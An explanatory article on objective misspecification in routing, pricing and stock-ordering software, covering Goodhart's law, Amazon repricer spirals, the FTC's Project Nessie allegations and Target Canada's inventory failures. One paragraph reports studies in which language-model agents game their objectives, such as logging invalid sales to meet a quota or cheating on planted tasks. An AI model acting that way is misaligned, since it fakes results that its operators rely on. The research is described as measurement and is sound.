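# Objective misspecification in deployed routing, pricing and warehouse optimizers

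## How an optimizer's objective can be wrong

An optimizer is software that chooses the option that maximizes or minimizes a stated quantity, called its objective. Companies and public bodies leave many routine decisions to optimizers. Retailers use them to order stock, taxi platforms to set fares and school districts to draw up bus routes. Objective misspecification is a gap between the objective and the goal that people wanted it to serve. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from AI safety research, where the early examples were game-playing programs, but the same gap can occur in ordinary commercial software.

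### The parts of an optimizer

An optimizer consists of decisions, an objective, constraints and forecasts. In a delivery company's dispatch program, the decisions include which van takes which parcel and how fast the round should go. The objective might be parcels per hour. The constraints are limits the program may not cross even to improve the objective, such as the length of a shift. The program also needs forecasts, such as how long the ring road takes on a wet Friday and how many customers will be at home, to estimate the results of each decision before anyone has tried it.

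The objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually care about. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that designers of machine learning systems must write the objective as a mathematical expression, which rarely captures a complicated goal. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy that goes into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system turns out to do). Better engineering can narrow the gap between the first two but probably cannot close it. Human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many edge cases unstated, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out, so nobody can write all of them down. Cost also matters, because a dispatch program can record minutes for almost nothing, while a driver's fatigue is expensive to measure.

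### A worked example

Suppose a delivery service can run at any speed x, in arbitrary units, and the service's true value to its owner is x − x²/500. Here x is the owner's gain from faster delivery, and x²/500 is the loss from crashes, broken parcels and drivers who quit. The software maximizes x alone, subject to a cap of 350.

| Speed | Software's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 105 |
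| 200 | 200 | 120 |
| 250 | 250 | 125 |
| 300 | 300 | 120 |
| 350 | 350 | 105 |

At speed x, each extra unit of speed adds 1 to the gain and x/250 to the cost. The two are equal at a speed of 250, and each unit beyond that adds more cost than gain. The software goes to 350 anyway, where the owner nets 105, the same as at 150.

An owner who had tried the service at speeds of 150 and then 200 would have seen score and value rise together, and would have had decent reason to trust the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to rank outcomes in the same order as the true goal. The delivery objective ranks speeds correctly below 250 but backwards above it, so a cap at 250 would have made this crude objective harmless. Such limits may be why so many crude objectives cause no trouble, since operators often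 run machine learning models alongside explicit rules that block unwanted behaviour, as Rudner and Toner note.

### Goodhart's law

The rise and fall in the table is the standard picture of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when it is put under pressure for control purposes. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later and is too strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, attribute the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its spread to Marilyn Strathern, both in the 1990s.

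Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often the law holds. They randomly generated many small decision problems, gave each a true reward and a series of proxies at varying distances from it, and optimized the proxies increasingly hard. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. On the paper's scale for measuring drops, where 0 is the worst attainable result and 1 the best, the delivery example loses 0.16 (20 points out of 125). The 19.3% applies to these artificial problems and is not an estimate for commercial software. Still, it shows that optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always end badly. The paper also derives a rule for stopping the optimization before the drop.

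The harm from optimizing a proxy depends largely on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimizing the measure does little harm. If extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error and goal are independent, and add a benign case in which the measure becomes less and less informative at the highest scores while the goal keeps improving. An optimizer's owner cannot tell which case applies from a trial run on ordinary days, because it contains few extremes.

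### Four ways an objective goes wrong

The delivery software fails because its objective leaves out a cost. Economists call such a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside the decision. A warehouse work rate that counts items handled but not the strain of handling them leaves out a cost in the same way.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an incomplete objective can cause. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. If the machine settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is as low as it can go, because resources spent on those attributes do not advance the objective. That outcome may be tolerable, but the main theorem gives two conditions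 under which maximizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, mentioning a different incomplete set of attributes or using a different algorithm does not help.

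The paper's example is a system that ranks content for users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. As the system optimizes those two, total value to the designer rises, levels off and then falls. It also eventually falls if the objective contains any other pair of the four attributes.

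The paper proposes two fixes. The machine can leave unchanged everything the objective does not mention, or people can keep revising the objective as conditions change. Both are difficult, because nobody has a list of what the objective omits, and revision works only if the machine changes the world more slowly than people can react.

It is less clear how far this result applies in practice. NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but the meta-review raises this concern about current real-world settings, and the concern seems fair. In the delivery example, the cap stops the loss at 105; without it, value would reach zero at a speed of 500 and keep falling. Real businesses have caps, budgets and managers who check the accounts. The theorem is most useful as a reason to ask what an objective omits and how far the omitted thing can fall.

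An objective can also fail because someone or something finds a way to score well on its literal terms without achieving what its author intended, which is called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled through the same blocks repeatedly instead of racing.

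*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) works out the simple arithmetic behind the boat's behaviour. Suppose an objective gives a small reward for reaching a useful step on the way to the goal, even one-twentieth of the reward for the goal itself. If collecting the final reward commits the program to a long stretch without any reward, its average reward is highest when it stays at the step forever.

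Like these two, most of the famous examples come from games and simulations, where the exploit is visible on screen and harms nobody. Rudner and Toner think the simplest failures usually surface before deployment, and that policymakers should worry more about subtle ones that appear only slowly or at scale. People may also game a deployed system's objective. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the possibly apocryphal story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding them.

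Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure specification gaming rather than just report anecdotes, mainly in AI agents built on language models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, put models into situations that resemble office work. In one, a model had a sales quota it could not meet with valid sales, and the researchers counted how often it logged invalid ones to reach the quota. Across four pairs of models, training that rewards successful reasoning raised the overall rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% to 77.9% across nine current agents. Both teams created the opportunities for gaming themselves, so their figures show a propensity and not how often gaming happens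 in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suggest that gaming is so widespread because reducing many values to one score gives very different behaviours the same mark, and optimization then favours whichever is easiest to produce.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) observes that much of the older evidence consists of cases that people noticed afterwards. Evidence on commercial optimizers has the same weakness, since reporters and courts record the failures and nobody counts the installations that worked. The gridworld paper also tests a constraint on exploits that had already been discovered. This removed the gaming in its small simulation, but a company could use the same method only against exploits it knows about.

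An optimizer's data can be distorted by a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the data it uses to compute its next outputs. Predictive policing is the usual example, and LaCroix (2026) explains the mechanism in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The software uses past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests depend heavily on where the police already go. If two districts have equal crime but one has 60 of the city's 100 patrols for historical reasons, that district will produce about 60% of the arrests. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests will send 60 there again, and collecting more arrest data will not correct the error. If the software gives the district with more arrests an even larger share of patrols, the gap will widen every year. A feedback loop can arise without bad intentions or even a mistake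 about the past. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speed to site windmills, but builds so many that they change the wind.

Finally, several optimizers that each work sensibly alone can produce a bad result together. For example, two competing delivery firms might each use software that goes slightly faster than the rival to win its customers. If both start at a speed of 200, each small increase benefits the firm that makes it as long as the other doesn't respond. But both keep responding until they reach 350, where each has the same share of customers as before and a value of 105. At 250, each would have had a value of 125. Checking either firm's software alone would have revealed very little of this problem. A similar interaction caused runaway book prices on Amazon Marketplace.

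### Telling misspecification from other failures

A bad result from an optimizer does not prove that the objective was wrong. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent, or if the system fails for an unrelated reason. Identifying a wrong objective therefore requires asking whose goal it was supposed to serve, whether that party would reject the outcome on seeing it, and whether a bad forecast, a software fault or a deliberate choice could explain the harm instead.

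The delivery example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose the owner pays for the crashes and the broken parcels. The owner would see that the software delivers 105 when 125 was available and would want it changed, so the objective is misspecified. Now suppose that the cost, x²/500, falls entirely on drivers and on people who live along the route. The owner's value is then x, the software delivers 350, and the owner has no complaint. The objective is right for the company but wrong for the town. LaCroix makes the general point that a system can suit one party and fail another, so calling it aligned or misaligned means little unless one says for whom.

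Or suppose that the company did include the cost in the objective but underestimated it, as x²/700. The best speed under that estimate is exactly 350. The vans would behave as before, but now the objective has the right form and the error is in a forecast. A typing error in the cap could also produce the same behaviour. Telling these cases apart requires the company's documents, its code or the testimony of people who worked on it, because the vans' behaviour would be the same in each.

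The question about deliberate choice is often the hardest. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) doubts that disasters divide neatly into misuse, misalignment and accident, because a likely route to harm is a system that gives one group what it wants at the expense of things the group does not own or care about. Grace is writing about far more powerful AI, but the pattern is familiar from ordinary business. Rudner and Toner, for instance, count social media ranking as misspecification because the companies would "presumably" prefer engagement without radicalized users. That may be true, but a company that earns money from engagement might also knowingly accept the outcome.

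An owner's actions after learning of the harm are better evidence of whether it wanted the result than its statements are. They are still imperfect evidence, because an owner may keep an objective it dislikes because replacing software costs money, or change one it was content with because of a public scandal. An owner that changes the objective before any outsider complains probably never wanted the result, while one that has known about the harm for years and left the objective alone has, in most cases, accepted it.

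## Repricing software on Amazon Marketplace

Amazon Marketplace is where other companies sell goods on Amazon's website, competing with one another and often with Amazon itself. Many of them use a repricer, software that sets a seller's price by applying a fixed rule to rivals' prices. A typical rule keeps the price one cent below the lowest competing price. Repricers are simpler than most optimizers because they do not search for the most profitable price. Sellers choose a rule because it usually brings profit, so the rule serves as an objective and can go wrong in similar ways.

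The site's design gives sellers good reason to reprice constantly. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon's software chooses one of them for the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson report that 82% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box. Of the factors they could observe, a low price mattered most for winning it. Amazon also gave sellers a near-real-time feed of the 20 lowest prices for a product, which is all the information a simple repricer needs.

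### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the two new copies' prices for more than a week and worked out why they were so high.

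Once a day, as Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Eisen came upon the spiral late, but the arithmetic from an imaginary start at $100 is simple:

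| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,623 |
| 30 | $125,310 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 50 | $14.6 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

At one round a day, the whole climb would take less than eight weeks. The calculated prices for the final stretch match those people saw. When Eisen's laboratory found the listings, the more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Ten more rounds give a figure within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, reached on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

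Both rules were reasonable. The seller profnath probably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. Its feedback record was excellent, so some buyers might pay it more, and if one ordered the book, it could buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. That plan required a price well above profnath's.

Neither rule would have done harm against a rival who priced by hand. If profnath had charged a fixed $100, bordeebook would have charged $127.06 and stayed there. Each rule used the rival's price as a measure of the book's value, which stopped working once the rival was calculating that price from the seller's own. Prices keep rising whenever the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have been enough.

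Neither program had a maximum price. Setting one in either program would have capped both prices. If profnath's software had stopped at $200, for example, bordeebook's would have stopped at $254. Both sellers would surely have rejected a $23 million price if they had foreseen it, since nobody would pay it. The rules were therefore wrong by their owners' standards, although the sellers probably lost no more than a few weeks' chance of selling one book.

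### The one-penny sale

Two sellers who each undercut the other create the opposite spiral, in which the price falls towards zero. Repricing services prevent this by letting sellers set a minimum price. On December 12, 2014, that protection failed at RepricerExpress, a service run from Derry in Northern Ireland. For about an hour from 7pm, third-party goods on Amazon's UK site sold for as little as one penny, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). One video game retailer, Go2Games, had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) reported losses as high as $30,000 for some sellers, and The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* reported that the total might reach hundreds of thousands of pounds. RepricerExpress fixed the fault by 8pm, and Amazon agreed not to penalize the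 affected sellers, as ChannelX (2014) reported. Sellers who shipped their own goods could still cancel orders that had not gone out.

Reports differ on the cause. Fortune describes a self-reinforcing loop like the book's, but downwards. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* instead says the software somehow ignored the minimum price. A loop alone is a doubtful explanation for such a fast fall. Amazon's documentation, as cited by Chen and colleagues, allowed a seller to change a price only once every 20 minutes. Two sellers could therefore make six cuts in an hour, and each cut would have to take off 68% to bring a £10 item down to a penny. A working minimum would also have stopped any loop.

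This makes the incident a software fault rather than a case of a wrong objective, because the sellers had stated what they wanted, including the constraint, and the program failed to carry it out. RepricerExpress needed to repair its code, whereas the two booksellers needed to change their instructions, which their programs had followed correctly. A separate check outside the repricer that held back any price far from the product's recent range could have caught both errors.

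### How common repricers were

People noticed both incidents because the prices were absurd. Chen and colleagues instead looked for repricers whose prices seemed normal. They recorded sellers' prices every 25 minutes for 837 best-selling products in late 2014 and for 1,000 in August and September 2015, 1,641 different products in all. Then they searched for sellers whose prices closely followed a target price over time, such as the lowest price on offer or Amazon's own price.

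"An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace" identified 543 sellers who were very likely using repricers. These sellers offered fewer products than others but had far more customer feedback, which suggests much higher sales. They also won the Buy Box more often, even when another seller was cheaper, so a customer who used the Buy Box without comparing offers could pay more than necessary. Where such sellers were present, both the lowest price and the Buy Box price were considerably more volatile.

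The number 543 is a poor guide to the Marketplace as a whole, because best-sellers attract more competing sellers than ordinary products do. The comparison also doesn't prove that repricing made these sellers successful. Amazon's software takes feedback and ratings into account when it fills the Buy Box, and a large, well-rated business is also more likely to pay for pricing software. The role of feedback makes bordeebook's plan look less strange, though 27% is a large markup to charge for a good reputation.

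### Higher prices without an agreement

Rules that undercut rivals usually push prices down when every seller uses one, but a small addition can reverse this. Suppose two sellers of the same toy each set a repricer to go 10 cents below the other, with a minimum of $10. Both prices soon reach $10 and stay there. Then one seller adds an instruction to raise its price to $20 every midnight. The other's repricer goes up to $19.90, because its rule is only to be 10 cents cheaper. If one or the other makes a cut every ten minutes, the price takes nearly 17 hours to return to $10 and averages about $13.50 over the day. Smaller cuts keep prices higher still, and with cuts of one cent, the price would fall by only $1.44 before the next reset.

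The seller that resets loses some sales just after midnight, when its rival is cheaper, but both then sell at higher prices for most of the day. A shopkeeper who set prices by hand could respond to the jump differently, such as by staying at $15 and taking nearly all the customers. A simple repricer can't do this, and the seller that resets can rely on that. Price data from third-party sellers on Amazon support the explanation that simple pricing algorithms can make it easier to keep prices high without any agreement, because they limit how sellers can respond to each other. Economists call this tacit collusion.

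Even without resets, competing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive price, the usual benchmark, which is reached when each seller maximizes its own profit given what its rivals charge. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) builds on economic research by MacKay and Zach Brown, which found that this can happen without collusion. It happens because pricing software ordinarily reacts quickly to rivals' prices.

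Two hypothetical shops, A and B, sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 120 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of the other's. If neither can react to the other, both charge $40. In a second case, B's software reacts within the hour, while A sets its price once a week and knows how B will respond.

| How B sets its price | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
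|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reacting to A | $40.00 | $40.00 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Most profitable reply to A | $42.86 | $40.71 | $3,214 | $3,315 |
| 10% below A | $54.55 | $49.09 | $3,273 | $3,749 |
| Same as A | $60.00 | $60.00 | $3,600 | $3,600 |

B's most profitable reply is $30 plus a quarter of A's price. When A raises its price by a dollar, B raises its own by 25 cents, so A loses fewer customers than it would if B kept its price fixed. This lifts both prices above $40, even though B is only maximizing its own profit. Price matching has a much stronger effect. If B copies A immediately, A cannot win customers by cutting its price or lose them to B by raising it. A then chooses $60, the price a single owner of both shops would choose. Even if B promises to charge 10% less than A, customers pay about $9 more at B than they would if B ignored A's price.

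Brown and MacKay's price data come from five large online retailers. Those that could change prices more often charged less, as B does in the two middle rows. This pattern fits the theory but does not prove it, because retailers that can reprice more often may also have lower costs.

Antitrust law has difficulty with this kind of harm. The US Justice Department has successfully prosecuted people who used algorithms to fix prices on Amazon, as Chen and colleagues note, but those people had conspired. A and B have no agreement, and they use simple rules rather than algorithms that learn prices by trial. Both shops also earn more than before, so the rules work as far as their owners are concerned. Only the customers would want a different objective.

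### Project Nessie

Amazon also sells products on its own site and has its own pricing algorithms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, sued the company in September 2023. Part of the case concerns two algorithms that correspond closely to the two shops in the example.

The agency alleges that Amazon usually prices like B in the bottom row, never moving first but copying rivals' increases and cuts to the penny, so that a rival gains nothing from a discount. Excerpts from the lawsuit in GeekWire's *FTC vs. Amazon filing reveals more claims about Jeff Bezos’ alleged role* attribute the design to Jeff Wilke, then head of Amazon's consumer business, who wanted to avoid a "perfectly competitive market". Amazon predicted that prices would rise.

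With the other algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, Amazon took the position of A. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) traces it to tests in the early 2010s, when Amazon raised some prices to see whether other stores' algorithms would follow and found that they often did. Nessie then estimated, product by product, how likely the cheapest rival was to follow an increase. Where the rival was likely to follow, Amazon raised its price, waited for the rival's software to match it, and kept the higher price.

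Sometimes the rival did not follow, and Amazon's price stayed higher for a while. Amazon allegedly considered this worthwhile if others followed at least 20% of the time. If 20% was the break-even point, one successful increase gained as much as four failed ones lost. That is plausible, because Amazon could quickly reverse a failed increase, while a successful one could keep earning money.

The FTC alleges that in April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, for almost $194 million. It also says Amazon calculated that Nessie added more than $1 billion to its profits from 2016 through 2018, even though the higher prices reduced the number of items sold. The profit figure excludes any extra amount people paid at other stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

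Amazon describes Nessie differently. A spokesperson, Tim Doyle, told GeekWire that the tool was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from driving some prices unsustainably low. It ran on a subset of products for a few years, did not work as intended, and Amazon scrapped it. On this account, the misspecified rule was the price matching, and Nessie was an attempt to add a price floor, whereas the booksellers' software needed a ceiling. The problem Amazon describes is real, since two stores that match and undercut each other can easily push a price below cost.

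The details in the complaint fit Amazon's account poorly. The FTC alleges that Nessie raised prices on products Amazon was already selling at a profit. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during the holiday season and Prime Day, when the press and the public were paying more attention, although a guard against unsustainably low prices would be most useful during big sales. After the 2016 holidays, Amazon allegedly ran Nessie on twice as many products to make up for lost profit, and in 2017 it allegedly expanded the program again to help close an expected $450 million shortfall in operating profit. Amazon paused Nessie in 2019, but in January 2022 a senior executive, Doug Herrington, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie" again. If these allegations are accurate, Amazon knew what Nessie did and repeatedly chose to use it, so the objective served the company well. However,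 the FTC is one side in the case and chose which company documents to cite.

No court has yet decided between the two accounts. In 2024 Judge John Chun, in Seattle, allowed the FTC's lawsuit to proceed but dismissed some claims by states that had joined it, as Fortune (2024) reported. In March 2025 New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their claims over what Law360 called the "price hike project". Much of the dispute since then has been about evidence. The FTC accuses Amazon executives of hiding discussions in self-deleting messages, which Amazon denies, and in July 2026 Chun ordered the company to hand over several documents it had withheld as privileged, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*.

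Chun will hear the case without a jury. An order moved the trial from October 2026 to March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). That date may also slip. A California judge has called a January start for a separate trial against Amazon unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between Amazon and the FTC over whether the FTC trial must move as well. On November 25, 2026, the two sides responded to each other's last major pretrial motions, which will help determine which claims Chun hears. Replies are due December 23, according to Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026). The most prominent figure in the case, more than $11 billion a year in higher prices for American consumers, is the plaintiffs' estimate for Amazon's pricing rules, not for Nessie.

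## Automatic stock ordering and Target Canada

Retailers that let software set prices often let it order stock as well. A supermarket with 20,000 products can't have someone decide every day how many jars of each jam to buy. The ordering program's objective is usually to keep products available at the lowest cost, which is close to what the owner wants. Most of its failures come from the forecasts and stock records it uses, or from the employees who run it.

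### How the software decides what to order

A typical program forecasts daily sales, often by averaging recent days. It multiplies the forecast by the lead time, the number of days between placing an order and receiving it, and adds safety stock in case sales are unusually high. The result is the desired stock level. The program subtracts the stock on record, including goods already on the way, and orders the difference.

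Suppose a shop sells 100 cartons of milk a day, waits two days for deliveries and wants 50 spare cartons. Its desired stock level is therefore 250 cartons. If the record shows 150 cartons in the shop or on the way, the program orders 100 more.

### The bullwhip effect

Suppose the shop forecasts from the average of the last five days, and one day customers buy 110 cartons instead of 100. The average rises to 102 and the desired level to 254. The shop orders 114 cartons, 110 to replace those it sold and 4 to reach the new level. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, the desired level returns to 250, and the shop orders only 96. The table shows what happens if a wholesaler applies the same rule to the shop's orders, and a distributor applies it to the wholesaler's.

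| Day | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 114 | 120 | 127 |
| 6 | 100 | 96 | 89 | 76 |
| 11 | 100 | 100 | 102 | 107 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

On all other days everyone orders 100 cartons. Each firm orders just 10 extra in total, but the distributor's orders swing between 76 and 127.

Supply chain researchers call this growth in variability the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) illustrate it with the "beer game", in which people play the customers, retailers, wholesalers and suppliers of a brand of beer. The players cannot talk to each other and see only the orders from the next player down the chain. Orders in the game always vary more further up the chain, so the effect can occur without software.

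Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, measure the effect in a model with a retailer and a manufacturer, where it comes from forecasting and lead times. The size of the effect is easy to work out for the milk shop. Let L be the lead time and p the number of days in the average. Each extra carton that customers buy raises that day's order by 1 + L/p cartons and lowers the order p days later by L/p. If demand on one day is independent of demand on the others, the variance of the shop's orders divided by the variance of demand is

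(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 2.12. Cubing it for three stages gives about 9.5, but this is too low for the milk example because the shop's orders are not independent. A small order tends to follow five days after a large one, and the next firm's rule amplifies this pattern. The exact ratio for three stages is about 13.5, so the standard deviation of the distributor's orders is about 3.7 times that of customers' purchases.

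Under the same formula, cutting the lead time to one day reduces the one-stage ratio to 1.48. Averaging demand over 20 days instead reduces it to 1.22, but a 20-day average responds slowly when demand really changes. A better solution may be to let the wholesaler and distributor see what customers buy, so that they can forecast from 110 cartons rather than 114 or 120. Lee and his co-authors write that companies in several industries have controlled the effect by coordinating information and planning. Orders also become more erratic when firms order in large batches or stock up during shortages and price promotions.

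Like the two booksellers on Amazon, the wholesaler and the distributor treat the result of another firm's rule as information about the market. Changing one firm's objective would do little to help.

### Phantom stock

An ordering program can also buy too little for months because its stock record is wrong. Most shops' computers update the record by adding each delivery and subtracting each sale at the till, without any check of the shelves. If a thief takes a razor, or a cashier scans one flavour of yoghurt twice instead of two different ones, the record shows an item that isn't there, which is called phantom stock.

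Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, simulated a year of sales of one product to see how much inaccurate stock records matter. Customers wanted about 10 units a day, and deliveries took three days. The program ordered 50 units whenever recorded stock, including goods on the way, fell to 41 or less. With an accurate record, the shop missed only 0.5% of demand. It missed 17% when one unit disappeared unnoticed for every 100 that customers wanted, and more than half when 2.4 units per 100 disappeared.

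A loss of 1% does so much damage because the errors accumulate. The reorder point of 41 is made up of 30 units to cover the three-day wait for delivery and 11 units of safety stock. At one missing unit every ten days, the safety stock is gone after about 110 days, although the record still includes it. From then on, the shelf tends to empty before each delivery arrives, and it stays empty for longer each time. If the error ever exceeds 41 units, ordering stops altogether, because the shelf empties while the record is still above the reorder point, and without sales the record can't fall any further.

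Faster deliveries made the problem worse. When orders arrived immediately, a 1% loss left about three-quarters of demand unmet, because the shop had less safety stock to absorb the errors. One possible fix is to set the stock record to zero after any day without a sale, which restarts the ordering. That works for a product that normally sells ten units a day, but not for one that sells once a month.

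A loss of 1% is realistic. Kang and Gershwin describe a test in which a retailer and a manufacturer tracked a best-selling product for eight weeks in dozens of North American stores, and the missing stock came to 5% of sales. But the simulated shop did not count its stock for a year, and employees in a real shop would probably notice a shelf that had been empty for weeks. The 17% figure therefore shows what can happen when software runs unattended rather than what shops usually lose.

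Wrong inventory records are common. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% of them wrong. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025) report in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* that DeHoratius and Raman also used a simulation to estimate that halted orders cost about 1% of sales, and suspected that the true loss was higher.

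Rekik and colleagues tested the effect in a British supermarket chain, where about 65% of records were also wrong. One store counted all its stock while a similar store did not. Sales then fell at both stores, but less at the store that had counted. Over two months, the difference was about 11% of average sales. All of the gain came from products whose records had been too high. Correcting records that were too low made no detectable difference.

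Each group had only one store, so a local event such as a competitor closing could explain part of the 11%. But it would not easily explain why sales improved only for products with phantom stock. Tidier shelves would not explain that either, because employees had tidied and counted the other products too.

The result also shows a weakness in how retailers measure the accuracy of their inventory records. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025) reviewed 37 papers and interviewed 25 retail executives for *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*. The most common measures count each record as right or wrong, so a forgotten box in the stockroom counts the same as an error that stops a product from being ordered. A store could therefore improve its accuracy score considerably without selling more.

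In September, Cardiff University (2026) announced a machine learning model that predicts which stock records are wrong, based on more than 1.3 million stock checks at six grocery retailers. It flags more than 80% of phantom stock cases before they cause significant lost sales. This figure measures detection, and the extra sales will depend on whether employees have time to check the flagged products.

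Phantom stock is a data failure. The program's objective, to keep shelves full, already matches what the shop wants, so rewriting it would not help. Phantom stock can also start a feedback loop if the program measures demand by recorded sales, because an empty shelf then looks like low demand and the forecast falls too.

### Target Canada

In 2011 the American retailer Target paid $1.8 billion for the leases of Zellers, a Canadian chain, and planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013. It had to open them quickly to avoid paying rent on empty buildings. The Canadian business filed for creditor protection in January 2015. A year later the magazine Canadian Business published an account based on interviews with nearly 30 former employees, who spoke anonymously. Target declined to comment on specific issues, so much of the account rests on the memories of people who had reason to blame someone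 else.

Before any Canadian store opened, Target bought a new ordering system from the German firm SAP because its American software could not handle Canadian dollars or French characters. Employees then had to enter details of about 75,000 products, and assistants straight out of school did much of this work. They typed inches instead of centimetres, entered a product's width as its length, or chose the wrong currency, and the system did not check for such errors. An internal team estimated that about 30% of the information was accurate, compared with 98% to 99% in Target's American system. In the autumn of 2012, the merchandising staff stopped their normal work for two weeks to check every entry by hand, which removed the worst errors but left many others.

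A small error could stop a whole shipment. If the system expected ten boxes of 100 toothbrushes and four boxes of 250 arrived, the warehouse software could not process them, and workers put them aside. In the stores, the replenishment program used the dimensions of each product and shelf to calculate when employees should refill a rack. With wrong dimensions, its calculations were useless. When the first three stores opened in March 2013, Target Canada's president, Tony Fisher, switched the program off, and employees walked the aisles to check the shelves. The company turned it back on later that year.

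The sales forecasts were also wrong. Target had bought forecasting software that needed years of sales history, which it lacked in Canada. Buyers instead used projections from the American headquarters that treated the new stores like established American ones, even those in out-of-the-way places. One former employee recalled a feeling that, after committing to 124 stores, "we have to assume sales will be good". Some suppliers predicted that Target would sell twice as much as Zellers had.

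Target therefore ordered far more than it could sell, and the goods arrived at its warehouses all at once. By the autumn of 2013 its three distribution centres were overflowing, and trailers stood outside waiting to be unloaded. Customers still found empty shelves, and the surplus made the shortages worse because workers couldn't easily get the right products out of the jammed warehouses. Managers at head office were slow to see the problem because their software often showed missing products as in stock. In February 2014 Target reported an annual loss of US$941 million in Canada.

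In 2014 a small group of employees discovered another reason for the misleading figures. The replenishment system had a function that told the distribution centres to send more of a product when a store ran out. Some of the business analysts responsible for it had been switching it off, which stopped the system from reporting missing products as out of stock. Their managers judged them by the percentage of their products in stock, and a low figure led to a phone call from a vice-president.

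Suppose a store had run out of 30 of an analyst's 100 products, giving the analyst a score of 70%. Switching off automatic ordering for 25 of the missing products would raise the score to 95%, but the distribution centre would no longer receive automatic requests for those 25, and their shelves would stay empty.

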